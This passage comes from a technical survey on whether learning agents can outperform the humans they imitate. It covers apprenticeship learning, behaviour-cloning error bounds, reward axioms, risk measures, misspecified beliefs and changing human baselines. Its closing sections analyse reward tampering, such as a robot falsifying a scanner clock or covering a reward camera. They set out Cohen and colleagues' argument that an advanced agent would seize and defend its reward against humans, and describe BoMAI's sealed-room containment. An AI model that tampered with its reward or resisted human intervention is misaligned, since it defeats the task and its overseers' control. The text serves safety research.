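trajectories. For two features, $\varepsilon=0.05$ and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 7,000, and for 64 features about 400,000. The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, because the algorithm assumes that the agent already knows how the environment responds to its actions. Without that knowledge or a good simulator, it couldn't compute the feature expectations of a new policy.

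The guarantee is also limited to what the features describe. If no feature records speeding past a school, a robot can match the driver on every feature and still speed past schools more often. If the true reward includes a term that the features omit, and that term always lies between −0.1 and 0.1, the robot may fall short of the driver by up to 0.2 more than the bound allows.

### Beating the human under every weighting

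Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, point out that the bound works in both directions, so an agent that matches the human's features does neither much worse nor much better than the human. For the agent to do better, they assume that the designer knows whether each feature is good or bad. For example, everyone agrees that punctuality and undamaged parcels are good, even if they disagree about which matters more.

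The weights are then non-negative and add up to 1. Syed and Schapire treat the problem as a game in which the agent chooses a policy and an opponent chooses the weights that make the agent look worst next to the human:

$$v^*=\max_{\pi}\;\min_{w}\;w\cdot\big(\mu(\pi)-\mu(\pi^h)\big).$$

This has the same form as robust baseline regret, except that the weights are unknown instead of the environment. The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the agent's advantage is smallest, so the agent has to maximise that smallest advantage.

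The following table gives four cases in which the robot beats or fails to beat the driver. The last column is the robot's advantage if punctuality has weight $p$ and undamaged parcels have weight $1-p$.

| Policy | Punctuality | Undamaged parcels | Advantage over the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.6 | 0.7 | – |
| Steady | 0.7 | 0.75 | $0.05+0.05p$ |
| Fast | 0.9 | 0.6 | $0.4p-0.1$ |
| Careful | 0.5 | 1.0 | $0.3-0.4p$ |
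| Fast or careful, by coin toss | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The steady policy beats the human by at least 0.05 whatever the weights. The fast policy is better than the human only if $p$ is above 0.25, and the careful one only if $p$ is below 0.75. A robot that tosses a coin at the start of each run to choose between fast and careful has an advantage of 0.1 under every weighting, more than the steady policy. If these are the only policies, $v^*=0.1$. The coin toss gives this advantage only on average, and in any single run the robot does worse than the human on one of the features.

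The game value $v^*$ is never negative. For any fixed weights, some policy is at least as good as the human's, and by von Neumann's minimax theorem the value is the same whether the agent or the opponent chooses first. The value is positive if some policy, possibly a mixture, beats the human on every feature.

If the designer doesn't know whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, $v^*$ falls to 0, because all of the guaranteed improvement over the human comes from knowing the signs. The opponent can then reward unpunctuality and make the steady policy score 0.1 below the human, so the agent's only safe choice is to match the human exactly.

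Their algorithm starts with equal weights. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features where that policy did poorly compared with the human. At the end, it mixes all the policies in equal shares. The number of rounds it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of features. For Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, the bound on the number of rounds grows slightly faster than the number of features.

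Syed and Schapire compared the two in a driving simulator with features for speed, collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and didn't care about collisions, while the "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Feature matching | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
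| Game | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Feature matching | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Game | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| Game without an expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The agent drove more dangerously with the fast expert than with no expert. To do at least as well as this expert under every weighting, including one where only speed matters, the agent has to drive at top speed, where it can't avoid all collisions. Since nobody can beat top speed, $v^*$ is 0 for this expert, so the theorem guaranteed no improvement over the expert, although the agent did have fewer collisions. Without an expert, the algorithm maximises the worst-case reward itself, and the agent drives as fast as it can without risking a collision.

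Like Abbeel and Ng, Syed and Schapire assume the environment is known, but they also sketch a method that doesn't need this assumption. The agent estimates the environment only where the expert went often, and treats every other action as leading to a dead state. The number of recordings required then grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of states.

### Beating most demonstrations instead of their average

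The methods above compare the agent with the average of the demonstrations, which is a low standard if some drivers are much better than others. *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) compares the agent with each demonstration separately. It describes behaviour by costs, so lower numbers are better.

| Recorded trip | Minutes | Hard jolts |
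|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 3 |
| 2 | 22 | 2 |
| 3 | 30 | 4 |
| 4 | 60 | 9 |
| Average | 33 | 4.5 |

A behaviour dominates a demonstration if none of its costs is higher. It is then at least as good for anyone who gives the costs non-negative weights, even if every driver has different weights. Ziebart and colleagues call a behaviour $\gamma$-superhuman if it dominates a randomly drawn human demonstration with probability at least $\gamma$. (This $\gamma$ is a share of demonstrations and has nothing to do with the discount.)

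A robot that matches the average trip dominates only the 60-minute trip, so it is 25% superhuman on these recordings. A trip of 22 minutes with two jolts dominates three of the four. To dominate all four, the robot would have to take at most 20 minutes with at most two jolts, which may be impossible. Each new recording can only tighten these limits, so with enough demonstrations there may be no behaviour that dominates them all.

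Ziebart and colleagues therefore minimise the subdominance, which measures how far the agent is from dominating each demonstration by a margin. One version adds up the shortfalls over all features:

$$\sum_k\max\big\{0,\;\alpha_k\big(f_k(\text{agent})-f_k(\text{human})\big)+1\big\}.$$

Here $f_k$ is the total cost in feature $k$, and the algorithm learns the sensitivities $\alpha_k$. Suppose both sensitivities are 1 and the robot takes 24 minutes with three jolts. Its subdominance is $3+2=5$ relative to trip 2 and 0 relative to trip 4, because it already beats trip 4 by more than the margin. If trip 4 had taken 200 minutes, the average trip would have been much worse, but the subdominance would not have changed. Bad demonstrations therefore have little influence on what the agent learns.

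The algorithm alternates between computing the lowest-cost behaviour for the current cost weights and raising the weights of features in which this behaviour falls short. A version that uses the largest shortfall instead of the sum has a guarantee for new demonstrations from the same distribution. For example, if 60 of 200 training demonstrations still lie on or inside the margin, the behaviour is at least 70% superhuman on average.

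In the experiment, twenty people each did a simple task 300 times, moving a computer cursor to a circular target. The six costs were sums of squared distance, speed and acceleration, each measured both along and across the line to the target. On test data, the new method dominated 78% of the human movements. A standard method that matches average features dominated 50%, or 72% after the researchers removed slow movements from its training data.

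Two human movements can't dominate each other unless they tie, so on average a human movement dominates at most half of the others. An agent that scores 50% is therefore at least level with the typical human by this measure, and 78% is well above that level.

But a computed path has an easy advantage over a wobbling hand, and the six costs may not be what people care about when pointing. The percentage is also of movements, not people, so it doesn't show whether the agent beats the most skilled participant. Ziebart and colleagues assume known dynamics and ready-made cost features, as the earlier methods do. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) uses the same measure but aims only for behaviour that the demonstrators would find acceptable, on the theory that people often settle for good enough.

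### Why small imitation errors can add up

Behaviour cloning is the simplest method and needs no rewards, features or simulator. The agent learns to predict the human's action in each recorded situation and then takes that action. It can't aim to surpass the human, but it might come close from the first step onwards, without any queries.

The classical worry is that one mistake leads to more. The recordings show what good drivers do in the middle of the lane, and a robot that drifts towards the kerb soon finds itself in situations that no driver recorded. Suppose a task lasts $H$ steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, and the imitator errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step in situations that the human visits. In the worst case, its first error costs it all remaining rewards, so the expected loss is at most

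$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon\,(H-t+1)=\frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$, this is about 5 out of 100 rewards for a task of 100 steps and about 500 out of 1,000 for a task of 1,000 steps, so making the task ten times as long can make the loss 100 times as large.

If the human could always recover from a wrong action while losing at most $c$, the total loss would grow only in proportion to $H$, provided that the imitator also knew how to recover. The DAgger algorithm teaches recovery by letting the imitator act while an expert labels each situation with the correct action. The expert must be available during training, and without a simulator, the imitator makes its mistakes in the real environment.

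Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that recordings alone can often do as well. They train the imitator with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it by $\ln(1/p)$ if it gave probability $p$ to the action the human took. This is also the usual loss for training language models. Suppose the human always takes the same action in the same situation, and the human's policy is one of $|\Pi|$ candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, $n$ recordings then give

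$$V^{\pi^h}-V^{\pi}\le\frac{8R\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n},$$

where values are undiscounted totals and $R$ is the largest total reward in one run. If $R=H$, the loss grows only in proportion to $H$. With 1,000 steps, 1,000 candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and $\delta=0.05$, the loss is at most 8.5 out of 1,000. The classical bound, without its constant factor, allows 990.

The proof is based on whole runs rather than single steps. Until their first disagreement, the imitator and the human take the same actions and so visit the same situations. The probability that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether the human or the imitator is choosing the actions. A disagreement can lower a run's total reward by at most $R$, however many errors follow. An imitator that disagreed with the human in a noticeable share of runs would fit the recordings poorly.

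The classical argument loses a factor of $H$ because it combines two worst cases that cannot occur together. Errors are hardest to detect when they all fall in a few rare runs, but they do the most damage when each falls in a different run.

The improvement depends on two conditions that a human driver may not meet.

| Human and candidate policies | Loss over $H$ steps, up to constants and logarithms |
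|---|---|
| Predictable human, same rule at every step | $H\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n$ |
| Predictable human, separate rule for each step | $H^2\ln\lvert\Pi_1\rvert/n$, with $\lvert\Pi_1\rvert$ candidates per step |
| Human who acts partly at random, same rule at every step | $H\sqrt{\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/n}$ |

If every step has its own rule, the imitator has much more to learn, and its loss again grows with the square of the horizon. Asking an expert during training can help in that case. Foster and colleagues prove that when one rule covers all steps, no method can in general improve on a loss proportional to $H/n$, even if it can question the expert.

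The last row matters more for people because they rarely do exactly the same thing twice. In the example with 10,000 recordings, the loss rises to roughly 30 out of 1,000, ignoring constants. If the task becomes twice as long, the imitator needs about four times as many recordings to keep its total loss the same. Foster and colleagues prove that this can't be avoided in general. The loss is smaller if the human's random choices make little difference to later rewards.

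The paper's experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game support the main result. With total rewards kept on the same scale, the loss stayed the same or fell slightly as the tasks got longer. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, which are easier to imitate than people because another neural network can represent them well.

The assumption most likely to fail is that the human's policy is among the candidates. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies the case where it isn't. The bound then includes the best candidate's error multiplied by about $H\ln W$, where $H$ is the task length and $W$ limits the ratio of the human's action probabilities to the candidates'. The same small mismatch therefore loosens the bound more on a longer task, and more recordings don't remove this term.

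When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an imitator will almost never choose exactly the human's action, so the probability that they disagree at some point is close to 1 and the argument about whole runs is of little use. If the robot is unstable, a steering error of a millimetre might double at each step and reach a metre after ten steps. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with $H$ in such environments, even if the imitator predicts the human's actions as accurately as the data allow. Longer recordings don't help, because the human in them never makes the errors that the imitator has to correct.

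More varied recordings can help. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) considers adding noise to the expert's actions while recording, so that the data also show how the expert corrects small deviations. The imitator can also use action chunking, which means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out as a block. Two robots with equally accurate predictions can still stray from the human's path by different amounts, depending on their low-level controllers. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) defines an index of how strongly the controller's settings turn errors in the actions into errors in position.

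## What a higher expected reward assumes

If a courier robot has a higher expected reward than a human driver, a company will probably conclude that the robot does the job better. This follows only if expected reward represents what the company wants, the robot's world-models include the true one, the driver stays the same, and the reward keeps measuring the task.

### Preferences that a reward can represent

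In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that a person's preferences between gambles amount to comparing averages of some number exactly when those preferences meet four conditions. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies these conditions to an agent's histories. Let $A$, $B$ and $C$ be probability distributions over histories, such as different ways a working day might go, and let $A\succsim B$ mean that $A$ is at least as good as $B$.

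| Axiom | Condition |
|---|---|
| Completeness | $A\succsim B$ or $B\succsim A$, or both |
| Transitivity | If $A\succsim B$ and $B\succsim C$, then $A\succsim C$ |
| Independence | For every $p$ between 0 and 1, $A\succsim B$ exactly when $pA+(1-p)C\succsim pB+(1-p)C$ |
| Continuity | If $A\succsim B\succsim C$, there is a $p$ for which $pA+(1-p)C$ is exactly as good as $B$ |

Preferences meet all four conditions exactly when there is a utility function on histories whose expected value ranks all distributions in the order of preference. The preferences don't fix the function's zero point or unit, so the percentage by which an agent outperforms a human depends on where we set the zero. For example, an agent with an expected utility of 0.95 is 5.6% above a human with 0.90, but adding 9 to every utility reduces the difference to 0.5% without changing the preferences.

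Every guarantee that compares expected rewards relies on these axioms, and reasonable people may reject some of them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, note that completeness excludes anyone who finds two values, such as happiness and justice, impossible to compare. They also cite the Allais paradox as a problem for independence. In the standard version, people first choose between a certain $1 million and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. They then choose between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million. Many take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second.

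In each choice, both options give the same result in 89% of cases: $1 million in the first choice and nothing in the second. Independence requires people to ignore this shared part, and the rest is identical in the two choices, so no utility function can produce both answers.

Continuity fails for a company that wants its robot to minimise injuries first and compares punctuality only between policies with equal injury risk. The company prefers an on-time parcel to a late one, and a late one to an injury. But it would choose a late parcel over any gamble between an on-time parcel and an injury, however small the chance of injury. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for such lexicographic preferences, which rank outcomes by one reward first and use the next only to break ties.

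A lexicographic comparison with a human is hard to test. If the robot injures somebody once per 10 million trips and the human driver does so 1.1 times, the robot ranks higher no matter how punctual either one is. A study would need about 16 billion trips by each to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

### From a utility to a reward at each step

The four axioms give a utility for a whole history, but a reinforcement learning agent receives a reward at each step. One solution is to define the reward for a step as the change in utility from that step. This always works in theory, but the reward may then depend on everything that happened before.

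For a reward that depends only on the latest transition $t$ (an observation and an action), Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. In terms of utilities, it requires

$$u(t\cdot A)-u(t\cdot B)=\gamma(t)\,\big[u(A)-u(B)\big],$$

where $t\cdot A$ means that $t$ happens first and then $A$. Putting the same step in front of two futures can shrink the difference between them, but it can't create a difference or reverse it. The original axiom expresses this without utilities. With $q=1/(1+\gamma(t))$, it requires indifference between two gambles:

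$$q\,(t\cdot A)+(1-q)\,B\;\sim\;q\,(t\cdot B)+(1-q)\,A .$$

If $\gamma(t)=1$, both gambles are fair coin tosses, and the axiom means not caring which of the two futures $t$ delays. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when there are a reward $r$ and a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1 with

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

The discount can differ between transitions. A constant below 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a discount of 0 ends an episode.

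Suppose a customer orders a pair of shoes and each shoe comes in its own parcel. The pair is worth 1, and one shoe alone is worth 0. Let $t$ be the arrival of the left shoe, $A$ the arrival of the right shoe, and $B$ a day without parcels. The left-hand side of the axiom is 1. The right-hand side is 0 for every $\gamma(t)$, because the right shoe alone is worth the same as a day without parcels. So no reward for single deliveries can represent what this customer wants.

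The problem disappears if the state records which shoe has already arrived, or if rewards can depend on the whole history, as in the general environments that Leike and Cohen use. However, their proofs also require rewards between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward at step 100 would have to be about 380 to change the total discounted reward by 0.01.

A designer may also care about the pattern of behaviour. Suppose a robot passes two junctions, and the designer accepts "left at both" or "right at both" but rejects any mixture. If each turn has its own reward, the two accepted patterns have the same combined reward as the two mixtures, so the mixtures can't both earn less than the accepted patterns. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward of this kind and gives efficient algorithms that construct one or determine that none exists.

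Whether the independence axiom covers randomness in the agent's own choices is a separate decision. Some algorithms add a bonus for unpredictable actions, so tossing a coin between two equally good routes is worth more than taking either. This violates the axiom if it covers those coin tosses. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) resolves the conflict by applying the axiom only to randomness in the environment. If a comparison with a human includes such a bonus, the human's score also rises for acting unpredictably.

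### Risk

Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 with probability 0.95 and 0 otherwise, while a human always gets 0.9. The agent's expected reward is 0.95, so it counts as better than the human under every guarantee that compares expected rewards. An operator who can't accept a 5% chance of total failure would still choose the human.

One alternative is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst cases. Ramasubramanian, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation*, define it for a cost $Y$ as

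$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y)=\min_{s}\Big[s+\tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-s)^+\big]\Big],$$

where $(\cdot)^+$ replaces negative numbers with 0. If the cost is the reward that the agent or the human misses out on and $\alpha=0.9$, this is the average loss in the worst 10% of runs. It is 0.5 for the agent, because half of those runs fail completely, and 0.1 for the human. The agent does better only if the average covers more than half of all runs.

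Stochastic dominance doesn't require choosing $\alpha$. One policy has first-order dominance over another if it is at least as likely to reach any given reward. The human is more likely to reach 0.5 and the agent is more likely to reach 1, so neither dominates. Second-order dominance requires only that every risk-averse person, whose utility $u$ rises with reward at a decreasing rate, rates one policy at least as highly as the other. Neither policy meets this condition, because risk-averse people disagree. If utility is scaled so that $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$, they prefer the human exactly when $u(0.9)$ is above 0.95. With $u(r)=\sqrt r$ it is about 0.949, so the agent narrowly wins, and with $u(r)=r^{0.4}$ it is about 0.959, so the human wins.

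Cumulative prospect theory describes how people actually choose. According to Ramasubramanian and colleagues, people tend to prefer a certain $500 to a 10% chance of $5,000, but would rather risk a 10% chance of losing $5,000 than lose $500 for certain. The theory evaluates gains and losses separately and replaces a probability $p$ with a weight such as

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\eta}}{\big(p^{\eta}+(1-p)^{\eta}\big)^{1/\eta}} .$$

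The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated $\eta$ at 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, and raised the size of each gain or loss to the power of 0.88. With these numbers, the result depends on whether we count rewards as gains from 0 or losses from 1. If they are gains, the agent's 95% chance has a weight of only 0.79 and the human comes out ahead. If they are losses, the agent comes out ahead, because the human's certain loss of 0.1 feels slightly worse than the agent's 5% chance of losing everything.

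| Criterion | Agent | Human | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 0.95 | 0.90 | Agent |
| Average of the worst 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 | Human |
| Average of the worst 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | Equal |
| First- or second-order dominance | – | – | Neither |
| Prospect theory, gains from 0 | 0.79 | 0.91 | Human |
| Prospect theory, losses from 1 | −0.11 | −0.13 | Agent |

Ramasubramanian and colleagues use prospect theory to make agents choose more like their users. Prospect theory is a poor standard for judging whether an agent does better than a person, because it also reproduces people's sensitivity to wording.

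The pessimistic agent by Cohen and Hutter doesn't solve the problem either. It is cautious about which world-model is true, but within each one it maximises expected reward. If it knew for certain that a plan fails 5% of the time, it would choose the plan over a guaranteed reward of 0.9, no matter how pessimistic it was.

A designer who dislikes risk can build that aversion into the reward, using a utility of the total outcome, or can optimise a criterion such as CVaR directly. The second option gives up the independence axiom, since no expected utility ranks all gambles as CVaR does. The first option has limits too. For agents that keep track of the reward collected so far, *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) proves that the problem reduces to ordinary reinforcement learning only for utilities that are indifferent to $\gamma$. This roughly means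 that shrinking all returns by the factor $\gamma$ never changes which gamble is better.

### Repeated bets

When results multiply, expected wealth can grow while typical wealth shrinks. Suppose an agent repeatedly stakes all its money on a fair coin toss that multiplies the stake by 1.5 or 0.6. Its expected wealth grows by 5% per round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But one win and one loss together multiply its wealth by 0.9, so its wealth typically shrinks by about 5% per round. The table shows what $1 becomes after 100 rounds.

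| Policy | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that stakes everything | $131.50 | $0.005 |
| Agent that stakes a quarter of its wealth | $3.46 | $1.86 |
| Human who declines to bet | $1.00 | $1.00 |

The expected wealth of the agent that stakes everything is more than a hundred times the human's, but the agent ends up with less than the human in 86% of runs. Its high mean comes mostly from runs with around 71 wins, and fewer than one run in 10,000 has that many.

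The physicist Ole Peters argues that expected wealth is the wrong measure for such a bet. It is an ensemble average, taken over many parallel copies of the bettor at one moment, while a real bettor goes through a single sequence of rounds. The two perspectives give different results for wealth in this bet, which is why Peters calls it non-ergodic and recommends maximising the growth rate over time,

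$$g=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac1T\ln\frac{W_T}{W_0}=\tfrac12\ln1.5+\tfrac12\ln0.6\approx-0.053,$$

where $W_T$ is the wealth after $T$ rounds. The best fixed stake by this measure is a quarter of one's wealth, which gives a growth rate of 0.6% per round.

Defenders of expected utility reply that their theory doesn't require people to maximise expected money. The growth rate is the expected change in the logarithm of wealth, so a person with logarithmic utility already makes the choice that Peters recommends. Someone with another utility function may reasonably choose differently. A charity that could use every additional dollar equally well might play 100 rounds for the enormous mean, despite having only a 14% chance of coming out ahead, and the long-run argument doesn't show that this choice is wrong.

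Peters and his critics often recommend the same bet but disagree about the reason. He justifies using the logarithm by the fact that gains multiply, while they justify it by what the bettor wants. For a reinforcement learning agent, the designer decides whether to use the logarithm when choosing the reward. If the reward is the change in money, an agent that maximises its expected total stakes all its money. If the reward is the change in the logarithm of money, the agent stakes a quarter of its money. Most of the proofs require rewards between 0 and 1, so someone has to choose a formula that maps unlimited wealth into that range, and that formula determines the agent's attitude to risk.

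The ensemble average does apply to an owner who can pool the results of many independent bets. If 1,000 robots bet independently and shared their money equally after every round, the fund would grow by nearly 5% per round. If they all bet on the same toss, they would gain nothing from sharing.

### Beliefs when the truth is missing

The proofs for BoMAI, Mentee, the pessimistic agent and Kosoy's agent all need realizability. Suppose the underpass floods on alternate days, but the courier robot still has only its two world-models, "clear" and "flooded". Of the parcels sent through the underpass, 90% arrive on time on dry days and 20% on flooded days, for an average of 55%. The robot starts with equal credence in each model and studies a log of 1,000 underpass trips.

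Each on-time parcel still multiplies the odds of "clear" by 4.5, and each late one multiplies them by $0.1/0.8=0.125$. Over many trips, the logarithm of the odds changes on average by

$$0.55\ln4.5+0.45\ln0.125\approx-0.11$$

per trip. After 1,000 trips, the odds against "clear" are typically around $10^{47}$ to 1. The robot takes the bridge every day and delivers 60% of its parcels on time. A person who noticed the pattern in the same log would use the underpass on dry days and the bridge on wet ones, and would deliver 75% on time.

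An agent that asks for help when it expects to learn something would almost never ask here, because it is nearly certain which world it is in, and its low query rate would make it look competent.

If two wrong models are equally far from the truth, the agent may never settle on either. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only a 40% and a 60% chance of heads. Each toss multiplies or divides the odds between the two models by 1.5. After 10,000 tosses, it is ordinary to have 100 more heads than tails, which gives odds of about $4\times10^{17}$ to 1 for the 60% model. With probability 1, the odds will later favour the 40% model.

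Statisticians have a theory of what happens to beliefs in such cases. In 1966, Robert Berk showed that, under suitable conditions, they concentrate on the models with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. A limited guarantee for prediction holds for any data at all. The mixture $\xi$ contains each model $\nu$ with weight $w(\nu)$, so it gives the data at least $w(\nu)$ times the probability that $\nu$ does, and therefore

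$$-\ln\xi(\text{data})\le-\ln\nu(\text{data})+\ln\frac1{w(\nu)} .$$

Over the 1,000 logged trips, the robot's total prediction error is at most 0.69 nats larger than that of the better of its two models. But that model's error is about 986 nats, compared with 413 for a model that includes the alternation.

A model that predicts well compared with other wrong models can also lead to bad decisions. If the bridge were on time only half the time, the robot would still prefer it, although always taking the underpass would be better. The theory for agents is harder because their actions determine which data they see. The economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo study situations in which an agent acts optimally under the wrong model that best fits the data its own actions produce. Such an agent has no reason to change its behavior, even if a human in its place would get far more reward.

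One remedy is a larger class of world-models. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that AIXI, which considers all computable environments, does reasonably well in all of them under some assumptions. But AIXI isn't computable, so a world that contains AIXI, or another agent like it, may not be among the environments it considers.

Another remedy is to prove guarantees that don't require a true model. The regret bound by Dong and colleagues is an example, though it allows a loss per step that never disappears if the agent's states are too coarse. Designers can also compare predictions with results. Under the robot's final model, about 200 of the 1,000 parcels should have been on time, but about 550 were. This comparison reveals an error that Bayes' rule can't correct, because the rule only moves credence between the two models.

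### A human who changes

Most proofs treat the human reference policy $\pi^h$ as fixed, but a person's performance can decline without practice. Suppose a driver delivers 75% of parcels on time when driving every day. After a year of driving only once a week, when the robot asks for help, the driver is out of practice and delivers only 50% on time.

The mathematics can include this decline, because a policy may depend on the whole history, which shows how seldom the driver drove. If the robot delivers 55% of parcels on time, it matches what the human would do given the robot's history, and the theorem is correct. But a driver who had kept driving would have delivered 2,000 more parcels on time in 10,000 trips. Regret measured from the start would include this loss if the reference is a driver who drives every day.

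Changes that leave no trace in the history are a bigger problem for the proofs. A driver may sleep badly, take a course or adopt habits from another job. The agent can then learn only the driver's average behavior over these unobserved influences, and realizability fails if no model in its class describes that average correctly. The driver may also improve, for example by learning a better route from the robot's logs, and an agent that only matches last year's driving may then fall short of the driver's current performance.

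The human may also face situations that no human would have got into. For example, the robot may ask for help while sliding towards the quay at high speed. The value $V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}$ from that history depends on how well the driver handles a skid they would have avoided. A driver who crashes once in 1,000 normal trips might crash in half of these skids. An agent that matches this performance meets the condition, although its crash rate is far higher than what people mean by "as safe as a human driver".

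Researchers can set a fixed human baseline by recording how people perform before deployment and reporting the date. To find out how people would do now, they need a group that keeps doing the job without the agent. The company may also want to know how a driver performs with the robot's help, because that could be the alternative to letting the robot drive alone.

### When reward no longer measures the task

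Even with a fixed human and accurate beliefs, an agent can earn more than the human without doing the job better. Suppose the courier robot gets its reward from a scanner that records when each parcel arrives. The robot could set back the scanner's clock and receive the full reward for every late parcel. A driver who never touches the clock earns 0.75. The robot earns 1, so it satisfies the inequality for expected reward even though it still delivers parcels late.

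Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022) that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably do something like this. In their thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera films the display, and a computer gives the number to the agent as its reward. Cohen also explains the thought experiment in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

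The agent can explain its reward as either the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Both explanations fit all past data equally well as long as nothing has come between the box and the camera. The agent can test them by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes to 1, the camera explanation is right and the agent can keep the paper there. Watching a human mentor doesn't settle the question, because the mentor doesn't interfere with the camera.

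A rough calculation shows why the test is attractive. Suppose normal work earns 0.7 per step and the agent loses one step's reward by testing if the box explanation is true. With $\gamma=0.99$, this loss is 0.007 in normalised value, while success raises the value by 0.3, so the test is worthwhile if the agent assigns the camera explanation a probability above about 2.3%. With $\gamma=0.5$, the loss rises to 0.35 and the required probability to 54%, so an agent that plans only a few steps ahead has much less reason to experiment.

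The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at forming hypotheses about how its environment works.
2. It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally.
3. It has no large built-in bias against the camera explanation.
4. It can distinguish the two explanations at little cost.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough available actions can probably manage it.
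6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win.

The last two assumptions are about whether the agent can get control of its reward and keep it when people try to stop it. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, published in The Conversation, adds that the agent would always have a use for more energy, to protect the camera from asteroids or human interference. It concludes that people would have to compete with the agent for all available energy.

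The argument can fail if any of its assumptions is false. An agent whose whole experience is a chessboard may never consider that its reward comes from a computer's memory. An imitator or a quantilizer rarely does what a human wouldn't do, as long as it has the right human distribution. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne have concerns about both of these approaches, and about short-sighted planning, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning, in which the agent infers the goal from human behaviour.

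The main objection is that an agent trained with rewards does not necessarily aim for reward. Training strengthens whatever behaviour came before a reward, and the result may be a program that aims to win games but not to get a high score for its own sake. Such a program could predict that tampering would raise its score and still not tamper, just as a person can predict that gambling would be exciting and still avoid casinos.

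One reply is that some tasks can't be done well without investigating where reward comes from. An agent that is given a new video game every hour has to find out what raises the score and then do it. This makes it likely that a very capable general agent can pursue reward, but it doesn't prove that the agent will do so even when that means doing the task worse. The objection doesn't apply to agents such as BoMAI and Mentee, which maximise predicted reward by definition.

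### BoMAI's sealed room

Cohen and colleagues place BoMAI's computer in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards. If the operator opens the door, the episode ends and all its remaining rewards are 0. BoMAI maximizes reward only within the current episode, so it can't gain reward by affecting anything outside the room, because its actions can have outside effects only after the episode ends.

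However, BoMAI has to believe this, and its observations may not provide enough evidence. It might instead model its reward as whatever number the computer's memory holds in the end. It could then try to persuade the operator to start an outside process that later changes the memory. This model and the correct one make the same predictions as long as nobody has ever tampered with the memory.

The designers therefore choose a prior that favors world-models that use less memory during an episode. Each world-model is a program with limited memory for calculations during an episode and unlimited memory between episodes. A model that uses $\ell$ memory cells during the episode gets a prior weight proportional to $\beta^{\ell}$, with $\beta$ below 1. A correct model can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens, while a model in which outside events affect the current rewards has to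 simulate those events during the episode. If the simulation takes 20 more cells and $\beta=0.1$, the prior weight of the model that needs it is smaller by a factor of $10^{20}$.

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its rewards don't depend on outside events that the agent's actions caused in the same episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign needs more memory than the true one. If so, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models goes to 1 as $\beta$ goes to 0. Their evidence for the assumption is that, among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This is weak support for a claim about every sufficiently accurate model of a room containing a person.

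A small $\beta$ also weakens BoMAI's performance guarantee, because the bound on its queries contains the inverse of the true environment's prior weight. If the true environment needs 1,000 cells, lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.1 raises that inverse from about $10^{301}$ to about $10^{1000}$. Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments about the time before the limit. They expect BoMAI to learn that an open door means no more reward well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans.

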